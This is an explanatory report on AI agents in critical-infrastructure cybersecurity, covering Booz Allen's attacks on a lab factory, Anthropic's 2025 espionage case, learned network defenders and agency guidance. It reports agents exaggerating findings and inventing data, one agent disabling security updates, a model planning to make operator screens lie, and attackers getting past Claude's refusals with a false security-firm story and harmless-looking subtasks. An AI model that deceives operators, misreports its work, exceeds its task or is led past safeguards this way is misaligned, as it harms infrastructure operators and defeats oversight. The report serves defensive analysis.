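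Simple checks are much faster than using a language model to judge each action. Ge (2026), in *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems*, tested a chain of four safeguards that took about 980 milliseconds in total. A language model that judged whether each action fitted the task accounted for nearly all of this. The other three safeguards, which isolate the agent, check its permissions and keep a record, took about 18 milliseconds together. If one action in 100 were malicious, more than three-quarters of the actions that the best locally run judge blocked would be false alarms.

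An operator could use a language-model agent to propose settings minutes or hours ahead, and leave the fast decisions to a conventional controller with fixed limits that the agent can't change. A planted instruction could still produce a bad proposal within those limits, so the limits have to be narrow enough that every setting they allow is safe.

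## Software agents that attack and defend networks

A language-model agent that can run programs can also break into computer networks. In 2025 such agents carried out most of a real spying campaign, and in 2026 they reached the control network of a laboratory factory within minutes. Other agents defend networks by isolating or resetting machines that seem compromised, although researchers have mostly tested them in simulations. Experts disagree about whether a defending agent should act without a person's approval. Waiting for approval may give the attacker time to finish, but an automatic response to a false alarm can shut down a healthy service.

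### The laboratory factory

In October 2026, the consulting company Booz Allen Hamilton published tests in which AI models attacked a copy of a manufacturing plant. The models met all eight objectives the company set, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026). In one run, a model was acting inside the control zone just over 16 minutes after breaching the network's outer boundary. In another test, a model found a robotic arm, took control of it and moved it.

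The isolated laboratory in Virginia contained hundreds of devices, including real industrial controllers, a motor drive and sensors. Its network had separate office, intermediate and production zones, as a working factory would. Booz Allen used two advanced models, which it didn't name, according to InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026). The models received the networks' address ranges and general directions, but no source code, engineering documents or guidance on industrial equipment.

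One test of an AI model showed that a single break-in can expose many devices on a connected network. A gateway in the plant's supervisory system had open, authenticated sessions with 14 devices, including every programmable controller the model had found, so anyone who controlled the gateway could reach all 14. The model took over the operators' display and noted that it could send commands to the controllers while making "the operator screens lie", much as Stuxnet did. Eurasia Review's *The Factory Is Still Running* points out that the model didn't deceive a real operator with false measurements.

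The models mostly relied on default passwords and on commands that the devices accept by design. A skilled engineer could have done the same, but Help Net Security reports that this work used to take several specialists days. Firewalls, separate zones and security software delayed some actions and blocked others, but the models often found another way around them. One controller at first rejected a stop command, and in one run a local setting prevented a remote motor start.

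People approved every exploit and every physical action, so the tests don't show that a model can attack a factory entirely by itself. The 16-minute time comes from a single run and may not be typical. Booz Allen chose the objectives and the environment, and it sells security products designed to stop AI attackers. Until someone else repeats the tests, they are good evidence that models can do this work quickly, but weak evidence about how often models would succeed in a real plant.

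There are some signs of similar activity outside the laboratory. In May 2026 the industrial security company Dragos reported that an intruder had used commercial AI models, mostly Anthropic's Claude, to map the networks of several Mexican government organisations. The AI identified a water-sector system as a possible route to industrial equipment, but Dragos found no evidence that the intruder reached the controls. Attackers disrupted water utilities in at least seven US states during the six months before October, causing flooding and loss of pressure, but nobody has publicly attributed those attacks to AI.

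### The 2025 espionage campaign

The best-documented real attack by AI agents was an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and described in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). A group that Anthropic believes worked for the Chinese state used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

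Anthropic estimates that the agents did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and decided when to move from exploring a network to breaking in, which stolen passwords to use, and what data to take. In a shorter summary, the company says people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per intrusion. The attackers got Claude to cooperate by claiming to work for a security company and by dividing the attack into tasks that each looked harmless.

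In one example, the agents spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the attack. Even at ten minutes of review per hour of agent work, one operator could supervise about six intrusions at once. The attackers mostly used standard, freely available tools, so the gain came from saving human labour rather than from new techniques.

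The agents also frequently exaggerated their findings and occasionally invented data. Some of the passwords they claimed to have obtained didn't work, and some of their "critical discoveries" were public information. The attackers had to check every result, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. That obstacle may have shrunk since. In September 2026 Booz Allen reported that a leading model could take over a network from start to finish without human direction, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen*.

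Anthropic's account is limited because the company didn't name the victims, could see only the use of its own models, and inferred the agents' share of the work from patterns of activity. It also corrected its first summary, which had said the agents made thousands of requests per second. At their peak, they made thousands of requests in total, often several per second, which is still faster than a person can type.

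Agents can also do damage without an attacker, and in 2026 several agents under test harmed outside systems without instructions to do so.

### Defence as a game

An autonomous defender watches a network and decides when to isolate a machine or restore it to a clean state. Most researchers train defenders by reinforcement learning, the method behind the voltage-control agents. They describe the task as a game with turns, in which the defender can't see everything the attacker does:

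- The **state** records which machines the attacker has scanned, entered or disrupted.
- The **observation** is what the defender can see, such as alerts and traffic counts.
- The **actions** include waiting, examining a machine, isolating it and restoring it.
- The **reward** is a score for each turn, which falls when the attacker does damage or the defender interrupts a service.

The defender learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions based on what it has observed, to maximise the expected sum of rewards, E[*r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₜ], over a game of *t* turns. This problem is a partially observable Markov decision process. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and the next actions, not on how the network reached that state.

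The CAGE challenges are public competitions for software agents that defend networks. The second simulates a network of 13 machines in three zones, according to *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026). The attacker starts among the office computers and tries to reach a server that runs operations. The defender sees four bits of information about each machine, 52 in all. *Beyond CAGE* (2022) explains that simulated employees also use the network and set off false alarms.

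*Inroads into Autonomous Network Defence using Explained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the scoring, which amounts to this formula for each turn:

*r* = −0.1*u* − *s* − 10*d* − *c*

Here *u* and *s* are the numbers of ordinary computers and servers the attacker fully controls. The value of *d* is 1 if the attacker disrupts the operational server, and *c* is 1 if the defender restores a machine. The best possible total is zero.

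The scoring also determines how readily the defender should react to an alarm. Suppose an alarm has a probability *q* of being real, and the defender would eventually lose *L* points by ignoring a real intruder. Ignoring the alarm loses *qL* points on average, while restoring the machine loses one point whether or not the alarm is real. If restoring always removes the intruder, the defender should restore the machine whenever *q* is greater than 1/*L*.

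The defender loses one point for restoring a computer and three points if an intruder stays on an office computer for 30 turns, so it should restore that computer if the alarm is more than 33% likely to be real. It loses at least 50 points if an intruder disrupts the operational server for five turns, so a probability just over 2% is enough to justify restoring the server. At that probability, about 49 of every 50 restorations would be unnecessary.

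This policy may be acceptable for office computers, but it would be a bad one for machines that run a water pump. If the penalty for a restoration were 25 points instead of one, the threshold in the second case would rise from 2% to 50%. A defender trained with the wrong penalties can therefore play its game perfectly and still be dangerous to install.

### What the scores show

A winning entry in an early CAGE challenge did well against two simulated attackers. *Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports averages over 1,000 games for each combination of attacker and game length.

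| Attacker | 30 turns | 50 turns | 100 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the network's layout | −2.83 | −3.56 | −8.09 |
| Has to explore | −2.66 | −3.22 | −4.58 |
| Does nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The paper concludes that the operational server was, on average, never compromised, because a single compromised turn would take ten points off the score. The average scores don't quite prove this, since an attacker who disrupted the server for one turn in one game out of ten would lower the average by only one point.

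The simulator also made the task unrealistic. *The Path To Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2024) criticises the second challenge because the defender could see the attacker's actions by default, whereas real intruders try to hide. According to *CybORG++* (2024), the software also had faults: only certain types of attack reliably reduced the defender's score, and alerts from some machines often failed to appear. A learning agent can adapt to such faults in ways that would be useless on a real network.

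The fourth challenge was harder because several defenders each protected part of a larger network, and the number of machines changed from game to game, so an agent couldn't memorise the layout. The best entry not based on hand-written rules finished fifth, behind four that were, according to *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025). Learning may still prove better on networks too complicated for hand-written rules, but the competition gave operators little reason to prefer it.

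### A defender for two water tanks

*Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems* (Le and Stadler, 2026) describes a more realistic experiment from KTH, a university in Stockholm. The researchers trained agents to protect a software replica of a small industrial network with three supervisory computers, two controllers and two water tanks. They attacked the replica repeatedly over 14 days and recorded the traffic.

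In *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure* (Pogorelec, 2026), the defender receives six packet counts every 30 seconds, which show how much traffic is crossing the network and reaching individual machines. It can wait, reset one supervisory computer or one tank process, or reset every machine in the supervisory and control zones. A reset restarts the machine and gives it new passwords and a new network address. This may remove an intruder, but it can also briefly interrupt the industrial process.

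The packet counts don't directly show where the intruder is, so the best agent keeps 500 guesses about the state of the network and updates them after each observation, much like the particle filter that searched for the transmitter near Reagan National Airport. The agent did almost as well as one that could see the true state, and better than two that worked directly from the counts.

The agent could make about 32 decisions in 16 minutes, a speed that would matter in an attack like the fastest one in Booz Allen's laboratory. However, the agent updates its guesses with a model of how the attacker behaves, and a real attacker may behave differently. The researchers didn't test whether it would work on other networks or against other types of attack. They also left operational safety to future work, though a plant would have to address it before installing the agent.

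### How the defender becomes a target

If an automated defender can shut down machines, an attacker may only need to make it overreact. Zhang, Goel and Ahmad (2026), in *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, warn that attackers can use ambiguous activity to make automated defences treat normal behaviour as an attack. For example, if someone sends traffic in the KTH network that resembles an intrusion, the defender might reset every machine and cause an outage.

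Zhang, Goel and Ahmad designed a system with two learning agents to reduce this risk. One looks for threats and proposes responses, while a more cautious one challenges them. The system must also gather certain evidence before taking disruptive action. If the evidence is weak or the agents disagree, it can refer the decision to a person. On a public set of recorded traffic from internet-connected devices, it wrongly flagged 1.8% of harmless activity, compared with 8.4% to 11.2% for three earlier methods. It detected 96.1% of attacks.

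Even this false alarm rate could be too high for automatic shutdowns. Suppose a network produces 10,000 events a day, ten of which are attacks. The system would detect nine or ten of them but also raise about 180 false alarms, so roughly 19 in 20 alarms would be false. In the researchers' test, 99.7% of alarms were real, but the published rates imply that attacks made up more than four-fifths of the test data, far more than most networks see. The data also came from ordinary attacks on devices, so the test did not measure how often an attacker could deliberately provoke mistakes.

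Attackers can also interfere with a defender while it is learning. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability in Autonomous Computer Network Defence* (Han, Hubczenko and colleagues, 2019) describes an early experiment in which the researchers manipulated the training of an agent that could see only part of its network. Their countermeasure applied the opposite of the changes an attacker would be likely to make. It reduced the attack's effect and did little harm to training when there was no attack. The risk still applies to any defender that learns from traffic an intruder can influence.

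A defensive agent is a valuable target because it needs administrative control of every machine on the network to reset them and replace passwords. An attacker who took it over could disconnect the whole plant or lock out the staff, and the commands would come from a trusted system. The gateway in Booz Allen's laboratory was an attractive target for the same reason. A defensive agent built on a language model may also be vulnerable to prompt injection through the logs it reads.

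Operators can limit the damage a defending agent could do by applying least privilege. For instance, separate defenders could each control one zone, so none of them would need permission to reset every zone at once. A fixed cap, enforced outside the defender, could also limit how many machines it can isolate in an hour. The cap would slow the response to a real attack that spread quickly, so operators would have to weigh that risk against the harm of isolating machines needlessly.

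### Whether defence should wait for approval

The main argument for letting defensive agents act without approval is speed. In Booz Allen's *Reimagining Cyber for a Faster Fight*, a simulated AI attacker took over the network in six minutes, while a conventional security team took 45 minutes to get from the first alert to its commander's approval. These figures come from research for one of the company's own products, but even a much faster team would have been too late.

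Booz Allen therefore recommends approving certain actions in advance, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen Report Warns of AI-Enabled Cyberthreats*. Software could then isolate a compromised machine, block malicious traffic or withdraw suspicious access as soon as the evidence passed a set threshold. Staff can undo these actions fairly easily, so a false alarm does less harm. By the earlier calculation, this justifies acting on weaker evidence.

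Collecting stronger evidence can also make automatic action safer. Booz Allen sells a system of decoys, such as false passwords that lead an intruder to a fake service. Employees have little reason to touch a decoy, so contact with one is much more suspicious than unusual traffic. Decoy files worked this way at the large heat plant in Poland. Booz Allen says its decoys and automatic responses reduced attackers' reach by more than 95% in controlled two-hour tests. An attacker with months to study the network might learn to avoid the decoys.

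The argument against automatic action is strongest for industrial equipment. MeriTalk's *Experts Urge Feds to Adapt Zero Trust to Protect Critical Infrastructure* reports that Walid Dimachkie of the security company Appgate told a conference in December 2026, "You cannot allow remediation to happen by itself," because the affected process might be supplying clean water to a military base. An action that is easy to reverse on the network can have physical effects that are hard to undo. For example, an engineer can reconnect a pump controller in seconds but can't recover water that has already overflowed.

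In July 2026 a policy paper in the Canadian *Balsillie Papers* series proposed a compromise for energy systems. Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani (2026), in *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence*, describe a "governance latency gap", which arises when safe operation requires action faster than people can judge or authorise it. They argue that people should set the limits in advance, in a document they call an autonomy envelope. For a power grid, it would contain:

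- actions the defender may take by itself, such as isolating part of a computer network or filtering traffic
- equipment it may never change without authorisation, such as protective relays
- a time limit on each action, which only a person can extend
- a fallback state for when its sensors fail or its confidence drops

A second mechanism decides when to involve a person. The defender must request authorisation or restrict itself to safer actions if

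*t* > *T* or *c* < *C* or *r* > *R* or *x* > *X*

Here *t* is the time the action has lasted, *c* is the defender's confidence, *r* is the estimated risk and *x* is the effect on other operators. The capital letters are limits set in advance. For example, a defender that is 95% confident might isolate an office computer without approval, but would need approval if the same action cut off a neighbouring grid company. The paper also calls for protected records of every decision, so that outside investigators can reconstruct what happened.

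Writing the limits down would help, because a company would have to decide before an emergency which actions are acceptable. But the paper offers no test of the idea and describes defenders with this much discretion as still largely conceptual. Its example of a substation that must be isolated within milliseconds is also hypothetical. Booz Allen's attackers took six and 16 minutes. That is too fast for a 45-minute approval process, but a trained person on duty with authority to act might respond in time.

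An attacker could also manipulate the measurements that the limits depend on. Convincing false evidence would raise the defender's confidence and make it isolate a healthy machine. Ambiguous evidence would lower its confidence and send the decision to a person. Hundreds of ambiguous cases would leave staff with a growing queue, like the one Waymo's remote assistants faced during the San Francisco power cut.

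### The danger of hurried fixes

Defenders must also repair the flaws that let attackers in, and AI now finds such flaws faster than many organisations can safely fix them. A series of outages in November 2026 drew attention to this problem. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, an Associated Press report published by KSL, describes failures within one week at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency (NSA). The aviation failure stopped departures across the United States for more than four hours.

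The NSA provides the clearest evidence that hurried fixes can cause outages. In October, AI helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems, including at the NSA, did "not come back up" as expected after engineers installed the fixes. The NSA said only that its network had gone offline during routine maintenance.

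The evidence for the other outages is weaker. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that banks also blamed repairs to flaws found by AI, but JPMorgan publicly cited only a software bug. Microsoft traced its outage partly to a hidden defect in a network fix it had begun installing in the summer, and said AI agents were not the cause. The government and the companies found no sign that the failures were connected or that an attacker had caused them. In *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026), former security officials warn that pressure to repair software quickly can increase downtime. The outages support that warning, but they don't show what happens when an autonomous agent makes the repairs.

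Waiting to install a security fix is also risky, because its release makes systems without it easier targets. Google reported in November that attackers use AI to study new fixes, work out which flaws they repair and exploit those flaws. Justin Cappos, a security researcher at New York University, told the Associated Press that AI is better at exploiting flaws than at repairing them, which would favour attackers until a fix is installed.

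Isolating a machine and changing its software call for different rules, because staff can usually lift a temporary block within seconds, whereas a faulty fix may leave a machine unable to start. If a vulnerable machine can work without its outside connections for a day, an automatic block gives engineers time to test the fix on a spare machine. A control centre whose operators need those connections to monitor substations can't be cut off in this way, so they have to prepare another way to operate before an attack begins.

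## What cybersecurity agencies advise operators of critical systems

Cybersecurity agencies from several allied countries have jointly published two documents for organisations that use AI in critical systems, one on AI in operational technology and the other on software agents built on language models. Both advise operators to limit what the AI can access and to make sure people can overrule or replace it. Most of this advice is good, but it is voluntary, and waiting for a person's approval doesn't suit systems that act within seconds. Many operators also don't know whether their staff could run the plant by hand.

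### Where AI sits in an industrial network

CISA and eight partner agencies published the first document, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, in December 2025. It sets out four principles:

1. Understand AI, including its particular risks, and train staff to work with it.
2. Consider whether AI suits the task, or whether an established technology would do.
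3. Decide who is responsible for the AI, and test it away from live equipment first.
4. Build in oversight and a safe way for the AI to fail.

The document sorts AI uses by their level in the Purdue model, a common way of dividing an industrial network. The lowest level interacts directly with the physical process, and the highest is the company's office network.

| Level | What it contains | Examples of AI use |
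|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Supplying data to train models |
| 1 | Local controllers | Small models that detect anomalies, balance loads or maintain a safe state |
| 2 | Systems that supervise one process | Spotting early signs of equipment faults |
| 3 | Systems that supervise the whole site | Predicting maintenance needs and advising operators |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Language models and agents for office work, and analysis of unusual behaviour |

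Predictive models typically run at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5, sometimes on data exported from the plant. This is common practice, not a rule. The agencies are much firmer about safety, writing that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology because they can invent plausible but false information. "Safety" here means preventing physical harm, so the judgement doesn't cover a language model that drafts a maintenance schedule. It also doesn't rule out other kinds of learned model in local controllers, although the agencies doubt that AI in general is reliable enough to make critical decisions independently.

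### Sending data out instead of letting AI in

An AI service that logs in to a plant's network to collect data needs a connection that an attacker could also use. CISA and its partners prefer a "push-based" design, in which the plant sends selected readings out and the AI has no standing access to the plant. When the data must enter a business network, they recommend a one-way transfer.

One of the document's examples is a fictional company that wants to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. In a push-based design, the readings go out to the AI and its forecasts go to the maintenance team. An attacker who took over the AI could make the company replace parts too early or miss a fault, but couldn't use it to switch the generator off. In Booz Allen's laboratory plant, by contrast, anyone who controlled one gateway could reach 14 devices.

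The protection ends once an operator lets the AI write settings back to the plant, and some operators already do. A survey by the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation, found that 37% of organisations had deployed or were piloting AI for automation, production optimisation or process control, according to Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* (2026). Of the AI deployments in operation, 26% could write data or commands to control systems, mostly through a cloud connection, and respondents were unsure whether another 26% could. Such a system often combines an AI platform, a cloud host and another company's control equipment, and none of the three suppliers documents whether the combination can send commands.

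CISA and its partners advise operators to require vendors by contract to disclose any AI in their products and let the operator turn it off. Operators should also ask whether a product can work without a constant connection to the vendor. If AI influences control, the agencies recommend that the operator set performance and safety thresholds below which the plant returns to conventional automation or manual operation. They also recommend logging the AI's actions under a separate identity, so that investigators can distinguish them from the actions of staff and other machines.

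### Giving agents as little access as possible

The second document, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (May 2026), mainly concerns agents built on language models. Its lead author is the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC), and its five co-authors include CISA and the US National Security Agency (NSA).

In one of its scenarios, a company uses an agent to approve purchases and write to suppliers. To save effort, the company gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews these permissions only once, when it installs the agent. Other agents come to rely on the agent's output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool that the agent uses and gains all of the agent's access. The agent becomes a "confused deputy", a trusted program that an attacker can trick into misusing its authority. The attacker changes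 contracts and approves payments, which appear in the logs as the trusted agent's normal activity.

The agencies use the scenario to illustrate the first of their five kinds of risk, but it also shows three of the others:

- Privilege risks come from giving an agent more access than it needs. The purchasing agent could change contracts even when its task was to answer an email.
- Design and configuration risks come from a poor set-up, such as reviewing permissions once instead of at every request.
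- Behaviour risks arise when an agent pursues its goal in a way nobody intended. The purchasing agent doesn't do this, but the agencies give the example of an agent that is told to keep a system running and turns off security updates to avoid restarts.
- Structural risks come from the connections between agents. Because other agents trusted the purchasing agent, its false approvals could mislead them too.
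- Accountability risks arise when nobody can trace who or what caused an action, as with the company's normal-looking logs.

The main defence is strict control of identity and access. Each agent gets its own cryptographic identity and an entry in a register, and other systems refuse any agent that isn't listed. An agent's permissions cover only the current task and expire when the task ends, and a central service rechecks them at every request. Agents can't extend their own permissions or write to the logs, and people, not agents, decide which actions need approval. In the purchasing scenario, the attacker would gain only the permissions for the task in progress, and a large payment would still need a person's approval.

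These controls also help staff stop an agent that an attacker has taken over. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports on a May 2026 workshop with more than 400 participants. The workshop found that disconnecting one computer may not be enough, because an agent can act through many tools and services. Cancelling the agent's credentials could cut it off from all of them, but the workshop identified this as an area that needs more work.

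A registered agent can still follow a planted instruction. ASD's ACSC and its partners suggest requiring several agents to approve each action with moderate stakes. If all the agents use the same model, they could all fail in the same way, which would defeat this protection.

The agencies also say organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. This fits poorly with the rest of their document, which recommends approval procedures for high-stakes actions. The document also opens by stating that agents increasingly operate across critical infrastructure and defence and support "mission-critical capabilities". The agencies may have expected some organisations to ignore the limit and wanted to help them too. But a company could adopt the controls, ignore the limit and still claim to follow most of the guidance.

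It isn't clear how widely industrial companies already use such agents. Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026) describes a survey in which 5.0% of respondents used agents in production to secure operational technology and 16.2% were testing them. Only 11.9% had formally mapped which AI decisions could affect physical processes, safety systems or continued operation. Without such a map, an operator can't reliably tell which tasks are low-risk. Two security vendors helped sponsor the survey, so they had an interest in showing a gap.

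### Assuming the attacker is already inside

In April 2026, CISA, the FBI and the departments of War, Energy and State published a guide to zero trust in operational technology, according to ExecutiveGov, a news site about the US government. The NSA followed that autumn with an information sheet on zero trust, mainly for owners of national security systems, military networks and defence contractors' networks.

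The push-based design protects the boundary between a plant and an outside AI. Zero trust assumes that an attacker may have already crossed that boundary, so the network keeps verifying users, devices, workflows and communications. In Poland, attackers went through a wind farm's router to stop controllers at a heat plant. With zero trust, the heat plant would have refused commands from the router, because a wind farm has no reason to send them.

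The NSA presents the approach as an extra layer of defence for both old and new equipment. Many old controllers can't check a digital signature, so the operator has to put a newer device in front of them to do it. Each check takes time, so engineers need to measure the delay before adding a check to a fast control loop.

### Approval by a person when time is short

In both joint documents, the agencies rely on people to approve important actions but recognise that people may be too slow. ASD's ACSC and its partners warn that agents can act faster than people can monitor them. Where this happens, people have to approve limits in advance instead.

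Michael Hoffman, who wrote the SANS report on AI and industrial systems, recommends four checks between an AI and a controller, according to Help Net Security. The system should:

- reject values outside the equipment's limits
- cap how fast values can change
- flag anything outside the normal range
- require a person to approve changes that affect safety

The cap on speed can give staff time to respond. Suppose a tank is at 60°C and becomes dangerous at 80°C, and the controller lets the AI raise the target temperature by at most 1°C a minute. The time to harm, *H*, is then at least

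(80 − 60) / 1 = 20 minutes

If 65°C is the top of the normal range, an alarm at that temperature leaves staff about 15 minutes to act. The first check should stop the AI from choosing a dangerous temperature, but the cap still helps if somebody has set the check's limit wrongly.

A cap restricts only the AI's commands, so it can't slow a danger that spreads through the physical system, as the rising voltage did in Spain. The cap could also delay a necessary emergency response. The plant therefore needs a separate shutdown system that follows fixed rules, isn't subject to the cap, and that the AI can't access.

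Attackers can also target the person who gives approval. Staff at industrial sites often approve changes by phone or radio because they recognise the caller's voice, which an attacker can now copy from a short recording. One in five respondents to the SANS survey had encountered deepfakes aimed at site staff. Calling back on a known number would be an easy defence.

### Whether staff can take over

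Falling back to manual operation works only if someone can run the plant by hand. In another SANS survey in 2026, only 15% of 696 industrial security practitioners said their critical processes could keep producing safely in manual mode for more than 48 hours. A further 34% said they were partially capable, and 40% didn't know, according to Help Net Security's *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack, but their engineers aren’t so sure* (2026).

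The industry group OT Cyber Coalition cited the 15% figure in its November 2026 report, *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, according to The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure* (2026). The coalition's report draws on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants and argues that keeping essential services running should be a central aim of US policy on AI security.

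Security chiefs were far more confident than the practitioners. All the chiefs who answered the SANS survey expected their plant to keep running if attackers took over the company's office systems, and 62% expected to rely on manual controls for a time. SANS surveyed fewer chiefs than practitioners, so the comparison is rough. A plausible reason for the gap is that companies required their IT security staff to attend 83% of practice exercises, but required plant managers and front-line operators, who would do the manual work, to attend only 58%.

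The 15% figure comes from a survey question about running a plant without its central control system, which is harder than coping with the failure of an AI. If only a learned component fails, the conventional controllers can take over without anyone having to turn valves by hand, and CISA's guidance allows for this. The figure matters more when an attacker also disables the control system, as at the Polish heat plant, where the staff recovered by restoring the controllers from backups.

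Backups can fail too. Shankar Somasundaram, who runs the security company Asimily, said in *The energy sector’s OT cybersecurity talent is retiring faster than it can be replaced* (Help Net Security, 2026) that he had seen plants with a controller backup that nobody could confirm was correct because the engineer who understood the settings had left. In the SANS survey, 68% of respondents said that losing one or two experienced employees would delay their response to an incident or put operations at severe risk.

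CISA and its partners warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. The better the AI works, the less practice they get, so a manual fallback that worked in the first year may not work in the fifth.

SANS recommends testing resilience plans at least once a year with the operators who would run the plant by hand, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds*. Among organisations that tested annually and included industrial systems in their recovery plans, 46% said they could restore their most critical facility within a day, compared with 27% of all respondents. These are the organisations' own estimates, and well-run companies may be better at both testing and recovery.

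### Binding rules or voluntary guidance

The CISA document states that all its recommendations are voluntary, but some other security rules are binding. In the European Union, the NIS2 directive sets requirements for security and incident reporting, according to OffSeq's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue AI Security Guidance for Critical Infrastructure OT*. Member states apply it through their own laws, and it covers sectors such as energy, transport and drinking water. In the United States, the mandatory NERC CIP standards cover cyber security on the high-voltage grid. CISA can also issue binding directives to federal civilian agencies. In June 2026 it ordered them to prioritise software fixes by risk, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*. These rules cover security in general and don't specify when a learned controller may act without approval.

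The OT Cyber Coalition wants CISA to issue a binding directive on the operational technology that federal agencies own (Greig, 2026, *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules*). The coalition pointed to attacks on hundreds of water systems in at least 12 US states. Many of the affected devices were needlessly connected to the internet, had default passwords or had no password. The coalition's director, Tatyana Bolton, also cited an official finding that only seven of 22 civilian agencies had fully listed their connected equipment, and said that "guidance alone hasn't closed that gap".

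But the White House had already required the list, which was due in September 2024, so the finding also shows that a requirement can fail. The coalition responds that under a directive, CISA would measure whether agencies complied. Private companies wouldn't have to follow the directive, although the coalition expects some to treat it as a sign of good practice.

There is some evidence that regulation reduces harm. In a 2025 survey of more than 330 professionals, regulated sites had about as many incidents as others but nearly 50% fewer financial losses and safety impacts, according to SANS Institute's *New SANS Report Warns of Rising Gap Between Fast Detection and Slow Recovery Across Critical Infrastructure* (2025). Regulated sites may also be larger and better staffed, so the rules may not explain the whole difference. In a British survey commissioned by the security company Bridewell,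 35% of organisations named regulation as the main reason for their security spending, up from 26% a year earlier, according to Computer Weekly's *AI makes debut in Bridewell cyber security in CNI report*. Many of the organisations surveyed still didn't comply.

The main argument for voluntary guidance is that plants differ. John Strand, who owns Black Hills Information Security, told The IT Nerd that operators can't easily replace many old systems, and sometimes can't isolate them without serious operational problems. He was criticising guidance as well as standards, but operators can ignore guidance that doesn't suit their plant. An unsuitable rule could force them to make a dangerous change or pay a fine.

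Deadlines can also lead to hurried work. The Alliance for Critical Infrastructure, a group of large companies, published security guidance in November 2026. It warned that every change carries some risk and called for careful testing and staged rollouts, according to Business News This Week's *Alliance for Critical Infrastructure Adds Six Sector CEOs*. The concern is reasonable, even though the alliance's members would bear the cost of new rules, because the NSA's own systems had just failed to restart after urgent fixes. CISA and its partners acknowledge that international AI standards mostly address office systems, so regulators would also have little to base detailed AI rules on.

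The case for binding rules is strongest for basic measures. Operators can usually change default passwords, list their equipment and name a responsible official without replacing old machinery, and the rules could allow documented exceptions where they can't. Detailed rules on the design of learned controllers would be premature, but regulators could already require operators to record whether an AI can send commands to their equipment. This would take little effort, and the SANS survey suggests that many operators don't know whether an AI can do so.

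Bills introduced in the US House in November 2026 take a similarly modest approach. One would have CISA help federal civilian agencies see which AI agents run on their networks, limit each agent's access, monitor it and shut it off if necessary. Another would create a board to investigate major cyber incidents and recommend ways to prevent them, but the board would have no power to regulate. It could help operators learn from one another's failures if it published its findings.

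## A worked threat model for grid batteries run by a learning agent

The invented company in this example runs 5,000 home batteries through one learning agent, which its developers trained by reinforcement learning. Each battery can charge or discharge at up to 5 kilowatts (kW), so the fleet can draw up to 25 megawatts (MW) from the grid or supply the same amount. Every four seconds the agent reads the electricity price, the grid frequency and the batteries' reports, then sends each battery a new power target without human approval.

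The threat model also needs some local details:

- The batteries are in one town on a small island grid. The line out of town can safely carry 20 MW.
- Each battery stores 10 kilowatt-hours, enough for two hours at full power.
- The island's electricity market sets a new price every five minutes.
- Staff can log in to a website to override the agent or change settings.
- The developers install a new version of the agent every month.

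Apart from the learning agent, real systems work in much the same way. *A Novel System-Theoretic Matrix-Based Approach to Analysing Safety and Security* (Liew, Sabaliauskaite and colleagues, 2021) studies a commercial home-battery system that staff control through a cloud website. *From Balance to Breach* (2025) describes a cloud service that charges and discharges grid batteries based on readings from a remote frequency meter.

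### How much harm the fleet could do

Grid frequency falls when consumption exceeds production and rises when production exceeds consumption. If the whole fleet switches from charging at full power to discharging at full power, the balance changes by 50 MW.

This would barely affect a large grid. *The Dark Side of Flexibility* (Myrén, Afzal and Asplund, 2025) explains that the Nordic grid can withstand the sudden loss of 1,450 MW, which equals 29 such fleets switching at once. In April 2023 the grid lost 2,130 MW and its frequency fell from about 50 to 49.3 hertz (Hz) within eight seconds, but it recovered without cutting off customers. *Destabilizing Power Grid and Energy Market by Cyberattacks on Smart Inverters* (2025) cites a study of New York City that found too few electric cars there for an attack through their chargers to work.

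A small grid is much more vulnerable. *Electric Vehicle Attack Impact on Power Grid Operation* (2021) simulated 6,000 electric cars, with a combined demand of 48 MW, starting to charge at the same time on a seven-bus test grid. The grid's frequency dropped and never recovered. The chargers also drew a lot of reactive power, which puts extra strain on generators, so the comparison with home batteries is rough.

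The danger to large grids may grow as companies connect more equipment. Myrén and colleagues cite an estimate that Sweden's flexible resources, such as batteries, heat pumps and car chargers, would grow from 1,747 MW in 2025 to 8,000 MW in 2030. An attacker would still need to control a large share of them at once.

### From losses to unsafe commands

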